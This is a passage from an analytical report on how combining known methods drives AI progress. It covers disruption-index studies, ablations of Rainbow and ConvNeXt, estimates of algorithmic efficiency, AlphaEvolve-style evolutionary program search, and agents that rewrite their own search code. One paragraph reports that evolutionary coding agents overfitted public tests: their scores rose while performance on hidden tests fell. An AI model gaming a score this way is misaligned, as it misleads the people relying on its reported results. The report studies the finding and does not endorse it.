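The simulation makes recombination look easier than it usually is. Every circuit can be tested exactly with very little computation, and Arthur and Polak wrote the list of goals themselves. Their goals also had a regular structure, because a large adder repeats the design of a small one. The program often failed when they set random functions as goals. A circuit also does the same thing wherever it is placed, whereas a training method that works in one network may fail in another.

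### Breakthroughs that replace an older idea

Recombination is a good way to add new ideas to old ones, but many important advances make an old idea obsolete. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) argue in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* that breakthroughs usually happen by replacing old ideas. Nobody would think of combining a candle with a light bulb, because the bulb does the candle's job better. A microwave oven with a built-in television would be a new combination, but it would probably not replace ordinary microwaves or televisions.

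To test this, they used the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the works it built on. The formula is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k),

where N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. If 70 later papers cite it alone, 30 cite both and 100 cite only the references, D is 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005.

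Li and colleagues found that, across 34.8 million articles from 1900 to 2010, papers that drew on more distant fields were less disruptive. Their measure, "knowledge span", is the distance between the two most dissimilar fields in a paper's references. The finding therefore concerns the distance between fields and not the number of ideas combined, although they summarise it as showing that combining more ideas tends to produce smaller innovations. The relationship held in every discipline, period and team size. It also held among 3,382 papers that appeared in two versions, typically a preprint and a journal article, where the later version tended to be less disruptive than the earlier one if its span was wider (regression coefficient −0.24).

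The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 million works and added Uzzi's measure of unusual journal pairings, which was again associated with lower disruption. The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the share with unusual pairings rose from 20% to 50%. Highly cited disruptive papers usually competed with work in their own field, and 52% belonged to the same field as their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected by chance.

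Li and colleagues give Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers as one example. Its seven references were all to mainstream work in mathematics and logic, so it would score very low on a measure of unusual pairings, yet it laid the foundations of computer science. Li and colleagues think that deep knowledge of one field helps researchers notice where its dominant idea fails.

They also interviewed 20 scientists and selected the ten breakthroughs the scientists agreed on most, each of which had displaced a dominant idea in its own field. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the interviewers had asked for papers that "disrupt" science and given examples, which probably steered the scientists towards cases of displacement.

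The disruption index has problems. Each extra reference in a paper gives later papers another chance to cite both the paper and something it cites, which automatically lowers its score. Revised papers often gain references, although Li and colleagues list the number of references among their controls. Other researchers attribute the long-run decline in disruption to growing numbers of citations or to errors in the data. Li and colleagues reply that the decline persists among papers with few, moderate and many citations. But a 2022 study by two of the same authors, Lin and Wu, with James Evans, found that unusual papers were more disruptive. That study described each paper by its median pairing instead of its most unusual ones, so the direction of the result depends on a fairly technical choice about which pairings to use.

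Li's and Uzzi's findings can both be true because they concern different outcomes. A paper that brings an unusual method into an established field may attract many citations without replacing the field's main idea. The management scholars Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili found a similar difference in 2,384 nanotechnology patents. Patents that started new topics came more often from search within one domain, while broader recombination was associated with economic value, according to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary of the study.

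For AI, the most useful case in the 2025 paper is the Transformer, which Li and colleagues list as displacing long short-term memory, a recurrent design from 1997. The Transformer's designers built it mostly from existing parts, so an invention can displace an older method and still be a recombination. The evidence therefore counts mainly against very distant combinations as a route to breakthroughs. It has little bearing on combinations within machine learning, because these measures would mostly treat machine learning as a single field.

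### Why did progress not explode?

The number of possible combinations has grown enormously, but progress has not grown with it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divides growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and their productivity. In its best-known example, computer chips, the density of components kept doubling at a steady rate for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore halved roughly every ten years, and more researchers made up the difference.

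The measured fall in research productivity could have several causes. If researchers have used up the easiest ideas, an AI system that has read the whole literature only adds research effort. That would still help, but at the rate of decline found for chips, a one-time doubling of effort would offset about ten years of decline. If productivity fell because researchers can't keep up with the literature or repeat each other's work, an AI system that reads widely could raise productivity itself.

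Benjamin Jones, a co-author of Uzzi's study and a different economist from the Jones of the "recipes" model, described one such cause in a 2009 paper on the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can train for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrower specialists need larger teams. In his data on inventors, the age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* shows the scale of the problem, reporting over 1.4 million new articles a year in the Web of Science across 251 fields, an average of about 15 a day in each field.

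Teams are a partial remedy. In Uzzi's data, 49.7% of papers with three or more authors had unusual pairings, compared with 36.1% of papers by a single author. The bulk of larger teams' references were no less conventional. But teams take time to organise, and their members have to understand each other.

This is the obstacle that a widely read AI system would ease most. It can draw on many fields at once, and copying a trained model costs little, whereas each new researcher has to learn from scratch. The advantage is limited to what people have written down. Papers often leave out practical know-how and failed attempts, so a system could read the entire literature and still propose a combination that several laboratories have tried and abandoned without publishing.

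Wide reading helps less when components interfere with one another. Fleming and Sorenson (2001), in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*, argued that inventions of moderate complexity are likely to be the most useful. Combining parts that interact too little leaves little to discover, but when parts interact too much, a change that improves one damages others and search becomes very difficult.

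Suppose a design involves 20 choices with two options each. If the choices don't affect one another, a researcher can start from any design, test each change separately and identify the best design after 21 tests. If every choice may affect every other in any way, the researcher must test all 1,048,576 designs to be certain of finding the best one. Real designs lie somewhere in between. For example, the Transformer dropped recurrence, which had also supplied the order of the words, so it needed position codes to replace that information.

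An AI system can learn about such interactions if earlier papers report them. Many papers don't, especially when the combination failed, and there are no papers yet on how two newly invented methods affect each other. In those cases, the system has to predict the interaction or run the experiment. Better prediction would help, but predicting interactions is a different ability from knowing the literature.

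Even with wide reading, new methods would still often replace old ones, so the number of discoveries can rise much faster than the rate of progress. This is also a reason for caution about patents, since new combinations can appear steadily while what people can do improves slowly.

There is some early evidence on how AI affects the direction of scientific research, but it concerns scientists who use AI tools, not systems that do research on their own. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Researchers who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%. The first figure may partly reflect which researchers chose to adopt AI. Still, the two findings together fit the worry that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

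In drug research, AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty and in companies that knew the field well enough to reject false leads. The pattern was different after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Bazzichi and colleagues also report that Hill and Stein (2026) found an increase in basic research on proteins whose structures had previously been unavailable, relative to those with known structures. Proteins without known structures had been difficult to study, and AlphaFold2 supplied the missing information.

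## How much past AI progress came from combining known methods?

Citations show which ideas a paper used, but not how much each idea contributed. AI researchers can often measure this directly with an ablation, in which they remove or revert one part of a system, retrain it and compare the results.

### Six improvements to one game-playing program

DQN (deep Q-network) learned to play Atari video games from screen images. It estimates the total future reward of each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. By 2017 researchers had published many improvements to DQN, mostly tested separately. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of them in one program, then tested versions with one removed at a time.

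The scores below are medians across 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the average of a human expert.

| Component | What it does | Score when added to DQN | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Corrects over-optimistic reward estimates | 117% | Little change |
| Prioritised replay | Revisits the most instructive past moves more often | 140%, with double Q-learning | Large drop |
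| Dueling networks | Separates the value of a situation from that of each action | 151%, with double Q-learning | No significant change |
| Multi-step learning | Counts several steps of real reward before relying on an estimate | No comparable score | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the spread of possible rewards, not only the average | 164% | Drop, but only after 40 million frames |
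| Noisy networks | Add learned randomness so that the program explores | 118% | Drop overall, with small gains in some games |

DQN scored 79% and Rainbow scored 223%. Rainbow matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of a 200-million-frame run. Rainbow's lead over the best single improvement was smaller, at 153% to 125%, when games began from positions taken from human play.

Rainbow's gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Adding the separate improvements to DQN's score gives about 298%, even without multi-step learning, though this is only a rough comparison because medians don't strictly add. The ablations suggest one reason for the shortfall. Double Q-learning corrects overestimated rewards, but Rainbow's distributional part could only represent rewards between −10 and +10. Actual rewards were often higher, so the program underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues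 suspect that this limit had already counteracted the overestimation that double Q-learning was meant to correct.

Rainbow is also a favourable case for recombination because the team chose improvements that addressed different problems and retuned the most sensitive settings. Removing one part at a time doesn't show how the parts would behave in other combinations. Testing all 64 subsets would have taken about 640 days on a single graphics processor.

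A 2019 version of Rainbow learned from only 100,000 steps of play, and *CURL* (2020) describes it as essentially Rainbow with better settings. In 2021, Obando-Ceron and Castro revisited Rainbow on smaller benchmarks. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argued that such benchmarks can reveal different interactions between Rainbow's parts.

### Updating an old image network

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network design from 2015, and changed it step by step towards the design of Swin, a Transformer for images, without adding attention. Every technique it used already existed. The table shows the share of ImageNet test photographs that the network classified correctly after each step towards the final model, ConvNeXt.

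| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training | 76.1% |
| Modern training methods | 78.8% |
| Different division of layers between stages | 79.4% |
| Cutting the image into patches at the input | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately | 78.3% |
| Wider layers | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6% |
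| Moving the depthwise convolution to the start of each block | 79.9% |
| Larger filters | 80.6% |
| A smoother activation function | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |
| Layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0% |

The comparable Swin model scored 81.3%. Nearly half of ConvNeXt's 5.9-percentage-point gain came from applying modern training methods to the original network.

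Two of the changes lowered accuracy. Switching to depthwise convolution reduced computation, which let the team use wider layers, and moving it to the start of each block reduced the computation needed for larger filters. An AI research agent that kept only changes that immediately improved accuracy would have rejected both.

ConvNeXt V2, a 2023 follow-up, shows that two successful methods can fail to work together. Woo, Debnath and colleagues wanted to train ConvNeXt with masked autoencoding, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Simply combining the two gave poor results, so they adapted the training method and added a new normalisation layer to the network.

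### Why published gains don't add up

Rainbow and ConvNeXt are successes that researchers chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often a published improvement works elsewhere. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and tested them on the same language tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Many of those that did were either minor or originally came from the same codebase.

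Suppose twenty papers each report a 10% gain in efficiency. The gains multiply to 6.7× if they all carry over to a new setup, but to 1.33× if only three do. The other seventeen papers could still be correct, since a change may help only with a particular optimiser, dataset or weak starting point. Narang and colleagues also kept the training settings the same for nearly all the variants, and some might have done better if tuned separately.

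Even improvements that do carry over can overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. It reported each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the improvement cuts the training computation needed for a given result. A newer activation function gave 1.17×, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44×, and moving the normalisation step to before each layer's main operation 1.87×. If the gains were independent, these and two smaller changes would together give 3.55×. When the team reverted all five at once, they measured a difference of only 1.33×.

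An ablation can exaggerate a part's contribution because the other parts are still adjusted to the one that was removed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than in the original Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it.

### Which fields do AI researchers borrow from?

CHIMERA, Sternlicht and Hope's collection of recombinations, covers a much wider range of AI research than these case studies. Human annotators marked up 580 abstracts that a keyword filter had selected as likely to describe a recombination, and found none in 311 of them. Sternlicht and Hope used part of this set to train a language model, which extracted recombinations from the abstracts of AI papers published between 2019 and 2024.

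The model was nearly as good as people at recognising whether an abstract described a recombination. It scored 0.76 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, compared with 0.79 for agreement between the annotators. It was much worse at identifying exactly what the authors had combined (0.45 against 0.64). A separate language model later judged about 81% of a sample of 2,000 extracted examples correct. The 81% is higher partly because the judge saw only the examples the system had extracted, not those it had missed.

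The results suggest that AI researchers mostly combine methods from nearby areas. Blends join several concepts in one approach, and only 9.6% of them crossed disciplines, compared with 54.1% of inspirations. Among the most common outside sources of inspiration for robotics, cognitive science accounted for about 25% and zoology for 19%. For language research, cognitive science accounted for about 44%. Computer vision drew on machine learning, cognitive science and language research, and it took more from language research than language research took from it.

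CHIMERA shows that recombination is common, but it can't show how much progress it caused. It records how authors described their work, and it counts a combination that improved nothing the same as one that changed the field.

### Where did the efficiency gains come from?

A better measure of progress is how much less computation developers need to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. This looks like evidence for a steady flow of improvements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites older work by Katja Grace, who found a similar pattern of mostly incremental and fairly smooth progress in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation.

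Gundlach and colleagues dispute this reading. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. Each design's loss, its error in predicting text, followed a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is the training computation, A is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's training computation therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. An early-style Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements made little difference to how well the design scales.

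Measured efficiency can therefore rise smoothly without a steady flow of inventions. If developers switched to Transformers once and then only trained larger ones, the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word, would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but show no improvement over time relative to ordinary Transformers.

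They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and broke down the total gain. The gains multiply, so the shares below are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
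| Everything else measured, plus an estimate for mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The change in the second row corrected earlier advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing power to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training data should instead grow in the same proportion. This correction is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained.

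The total is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Even with the curves fixed to a result measured in the experiments, the total would be 485× if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860× if it were 25% larger. In either case, the two large changes would still account for most of the gain. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, which could reflect better data, improvements that the study didn't test, or errors in either estimate.

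### Replies and newer estimates

*The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, from the AI trends research organisation Epoch AI, accepts that scale matters. But it calls the extrapolation in an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study heroic, because the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation. Better data explains that improvement more easily than the rising value of old inventions does. The article's best guess is that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. This estimate includes data and the training that follows pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, whereas Gundlach and colleagues left out that later training.

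*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the study may understate the role of scale. The study treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed 2× gain, but Forethought cites one estimate of 7× at 10^22 operations and another of 20× at 10^20. In both sources, the gain grows with computation. If so, the largest improvement that the study counts as fixed would actually depend on scale.

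By September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treated it as conclusively shown that past algorithmic progress was biased towards large scales. The direction of the bias is well supported, but "conclusively" is too strong for its size at the frontier, because estimating that size requires extrapolating far beyond the best direct evidence.

A different explanation for the gains is better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that algorithms were starting to matter more, including the new optimiser Muon. Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest budget, the newest data gave a 12.0× gain and the newest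 recipe gave a 3.7× gain.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But independent effects on a test score don't have to multiply when converted to savings in computation. Multiplying the two gains gives about 44×, whereas Patel and Han's joint estimate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall among changes to the Transformer.

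Data may also matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully selected text because they have little capacity, while large models can use worse material. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that much past data work looks like something automated researchers could test by experiment, such as by training on different datasets and comparing the results. AI research agents would be better suited to making many separate improvements of this kind than to searching for the next Transformer.

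### Many small gains or a few large ones?

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. If the gains multiplied fully, one 10× improvement would equal about thirteen of 1.2×. He guessed that the total came to about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, suggests that this figure may count some hardware gains twice. For example, some engineering work may only keep a larger group of chips as efficient as a smaller one. Outsiders can't settle this because companies keep many of their methods secret.

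The public evidence on small improvements is more consistent. The LessWrong post gives a guess of less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, for changes to the learning algorithm other than the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Patel and Han's recipes improved by 24% a year. The 2.6× in the last row of Gundlach's breakdown works out at about 17% a year if spread over 2017 to 2023. These estimates aren't fully independent, since the post relies on Gundlach's work. They also mainly cover pretraining and leave out the shift to reasoning models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

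The evidence suggests that changes in model design have produced steady gains of roughly 15% to 30% a year, plus a few much larger gains that account for most of the total. Improvements in data may add further steady gains, which were about 50% a year in Patel and Han's small models.

Recombination could still have been important even though the gains are concentrated in a few changes. The largest change, the Transformer, was itself mostly a new arrangement of known parts, while Chinchilla scaling was tuning. But the whole 352× can't be attributed to recombination. The LSTM in the comparison had no attention, so the figure includes the value of attention itself, a new basic component from 2014, as well as the value of combining it with other methods.

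If AI systems found small design improvements five times as fast, a rate of 24% a year would become about 2.9× a year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for all algorithmic progress. This assumes that the extra improvements carry over to large models and that their gains multiply in full, which did not happen in the experiments above.

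## How do AI systems search for useful combinations?

### Connecting separate literatures

People were searching the literature for untried combinations long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that if some papers link A to B and others link B to C, then A may affect C even if nobody has suggested it. Researchers now call searching for such links literature-based discovery.

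In Swanson's case, A was fish oil and C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. These three properties were B, and papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have problems with all of them. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson connected their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

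A small trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah in 1989 partly supported him. They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and then exposed them to cold. Among patients with no underlying disease, the cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

Later predictions had mixed results. In 1988 Swanson linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate findings. In one 1996 trial, attacks fell by 41.6% with magnesium and 15.8% with a placebo, but another trial that year found no benefit. Some doctors already suspected that estrogen protected against Alzheimer's disease when Smalheiser and Swanson used the method in 1996 to suggest how it might do so. In a large trial reported in 2003, estrogen combined with progestin roughly doubled the risk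 of dementia in women aged 65 and over.

Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not have the predicted effect on C, because it may also affect C in other ways that outweigh the path through B. The method also produces far too many candidates. If a common intermediate such as inflammation connects to 1,000 treatments and 1,000 diseases, it yields a million hypotheses. Later researchers built software to rank them, but often judged it by whether it could rediscover Swanson's examples, which is weak evidence of how often new predictions turn out to be correct.

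### Evolving a pool of programs

When the candidates are computer programs, a computer can often test them without waiting for a trial. Evolutionary program search uses this advantage. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how Google DeepMind's version works:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a verifier that scores any new version.
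2. The system picks one program from its pool as the parent, plus several others as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores, then writes a change to the parent.
4. The system applies the change and runs the verifier on the result, the "child".
5. It adds promising children to the pool, where they can become parents themselves.

Recombination can happen in the third step. Arthur and Polak's simulation wired circuits together at random, whereas a language model can read two programs, take an idea from one and adapt it to the other. It can also add ideas from its training that appear in neither program.

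If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, the pool would soon fill with near-copies of one another. AlphaEvolve can avoid this with methods that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes as balancing diversity against performance. One, an island model, divides the pool into groups that evolve mostly apart. Another, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each type.

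AlphaEvolve builds on FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of language model samples, and required tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples. Its tests can run for hours on specialised chips, so they can include training a neural network. AlphaEvolve used two language models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better suggestions.

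AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. Anyone can check these results because each answer is an explicit construction or procedure.

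The gains claimed for AI training and chips are harder for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one matrix operation used in its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved little more than that. According to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, the speedup was measured against rules designed by experts. AlphaEvolve also freed 0.7% of Google's computing resources through better scheduling and made one implementation of attention 32% faster.

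AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in TPUs, Google's AI chips. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported that Google's chip designers checked the change. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) said that a circuit the system had proposed was built into the next generation of TPUs, and that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. All these figures come from Google or its customers, who have an interest in good results, and none comes with an independent replication.

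Researchers outside Google had no access to AlphaEvolve when it appeared (Scientific American, *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*), so several teams built open versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another open version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

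The open versions also let researchers see what happens during a search. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four such systems on mathematical and programming contest problems. The most common edit was tuning a numerical setting, but structural changes and efficiency improvements were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Each run lasted 100 iterations, but the best program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one, so most tests were on branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

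A higher score doesn't always mean a better program. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of the contest runs on private tests the systems had not seen, and two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

### Keeping only what improves

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised a much simpler method in March 2026 with a project called autoresearch. An agent works on a single training script instead of a pool. It edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures the model's error on text held back from training. The agent keeps the edit if the error falls and discards it otherwise. A hundred experiments take a little over eight hours on a single graphics processor, so a researcher can run them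 overnight.

This kind of search is called greedy, because each step has to pay off immediately. Suppose a deeper network helps only with a smaller batch, the amount of data that the model processes before each update. The errors might be:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Deeper network only | 1.004 |
| Smaller batch only | 1.002 |
| Both changes | 0.985 |

The greedy loop tests the deeper network, gets a worse result and discards the change, then does the same with the smaller batch. It never reaches 0.985 unless the agent happens to make both changes at once. With ten possible changes, testing each one and then every pair would take 55 experiments. A population search could test the ten changes, keep the three least harmful and test those in pairs, which would take only 13. But it would find the good pair only if both changes were among the three it kept. If the deeper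 network alone had scored 1.100, the population search would probably have dropped it too.

In *GEAR*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) found a milder case when they ran Karpathy's loop and three population searches for 100 experiments each. At experiment 2, the best population search increased the network from eight layers to nine. This made the network worse, but the system kept that version in its pool. It later found that halving the batch size helped the eight-layer network. At experiment 37 it tried nine layers again with the smaller batch, and the nine-layer network did better than the eight-layer one. It moved to ten layers one experiment later. Karpathy's greedy loop also got nine layers to work, after improving its learning-rate schedule, but failed both times it tried ten.

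To choose a parent, one of the population searches gives each program a score that starts with

g + β√(log(N + 2) / (n + 1)),

where g is the average improvement its children have made, n is how often it has been a parent, N is the total for the whole pool and β is a constant. The second term gives programs a bonus for being little used. A program that has never been a parent gets three times the bonus of one that has been a parent eight times. Further terms favour programs that differ from recent parents. The system also regularly takes an idea from a second, dissimilar program and adds it to the first.

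After 100 experiments, the greedy loop's error was 0.98232 and the best population search's was 0.97658, about 0.6% lower. The greedy loop made 97% of its progress in the first 25 experiments and none after 50. But it improved more in those first 25 than any of the population searches did, so the simpler method may be the better choice for a short run. Jeddi and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the differences could be luck.

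*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) tested six language models in Karpathy's loop. Each model kept between 22% and 28% of its changes. Changes to a setting or group of settings that the model had not altered before made up 37% of the attempts but 63% of the total improvement. This suggests that agents should explore more widely, though the study did not test whether making them do so helps. New groups of settings are also more common early in a run, when improvements are easiest to find.

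Models explored in very different ways. GPT-5.5 changed the same settings as in its previous attempt 64 times out of 100, while DeepSeek V4 Pro returned 60 times to settings it had tried and left. Widening the range of possible changes may help when a run gets stuck. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a version of autoresearch stopped improving, then began improving again after a language model revised the list of things autoresearch could vary.

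### Letting an agent improve its own search

An agent can also rewrite the code that controls the search. AIDE, an earlier agent for machine learning tasks, arranges its attempts in a tree and develops the branches it selects. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with a simplified version of AIDE that always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The paper's system, AIDE², used a second agent to rewrite the first. AIDE² ran each rewrite on a set of AI research tasks and kept it only if the average score on hidden test data rose.

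In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778 without changing the language models. A research agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

One change replaced the greedy search. The final agent has five general strategies, including cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and combining several models. It favours strategies that have scored well but still tries less-used ones. Every five steps, it takes the best program so far and tries to improve it with a different strategy. Rewriting the agent also made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for experiments. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes produced the gains.

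They also tested whether an improved agent was better at improving agents. An agent from the middle of the run led three new runs, and the engineers' agent led three others. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the results varied too much between runs to show a difference. The outer loop was itself greedy, so a rewrite that looked better by chance could become the starting point for all later rewrites.

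ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), combines several rewrites of one program without using benchmark scores to choose between them. The agent makes several versions of the program, each with a different improvement. It then compares their code and writes a new program with the mechanisms it judges compatible. Automatic checks confirm only that the new program is valid and runs.

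According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement, ELITE raised an agent's score on a set of software engineering tasks from 60.0% to 85.6% without using benchmark scores to guide it. Two methods that used benchmark scores reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took about 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. So an AI system can sometimes judge from code alone which parts will work together, which would save many tests. It is much less certain that it could do the same for neural network training, because the reasons a training method fails are often not visible in the code.

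### Borrowing ideas from other fields

The program searches above mostly work with the code they are given and what the language model learned in training. Retrieval-based idea generation starts with published papers, as Swanson did. The system finds papers relevant to a problem and prompts a language model to use them to write a research proposal.

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao et al., 2026) divides this work among three agents. The first reads papers on the problem and identifies a weakness that existing solutions share. The second looks for methods that have overcome a similar difficulty in other fields and adapts one. The third writes the proposal. For example, web search engines save time by using a fast method to select candidates before ranking them with a slower one, and a product recommendation system could do the same. In Swanson's terms, the shared difficulty is B, the link between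 a problem in one field and a solution in another.

The agents searched a database of 2.77 million ideas that a language model had extracted from papers. To test the system, Liu and colleagues took 277 machine learning papers from 2026, gave the agents only the problem each paper addressed, and blocked access to papers published after the start of 2026. Another language model then scored the proposals for novelty and quality.

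They also ran a version in which the second agent could search only the problem's own field. The table compares it with the full version.

| What the judge compared each proposal with | Novelty, own field only | Novelty, other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work in the same field | 36.3% | 67.0% |
| Solutions a model derived from closely related work | 33.5% | 35.7% |

Part of the 30.7-percentage-point gain in the first row comes from the comparison itself, because a method from another field will look unfamiliar beside papers from the problem's own field. The second row is a harder test of whether the idea was obvious, and the gain there was only 2.2 points. Measured against all the literature in the database, novelty rose by 5.3 points.

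Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so these scores don't show whether the ideas work. Two human experts who rated 50 proposals agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.56), and the language model's ratings matched theirs about as well as the experts' ratings matched each other. Srikanth and colleagues cite studies by Si and colleagues in which ideas from language models seemed more novel than those of human experts, but lost some of their advantage once people carried them out.

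### Merging trained models

Model merging combines trained models by doing arithmetic on their parameters (weights). It needs no further training, so a developer can test a merged model soon after making it.

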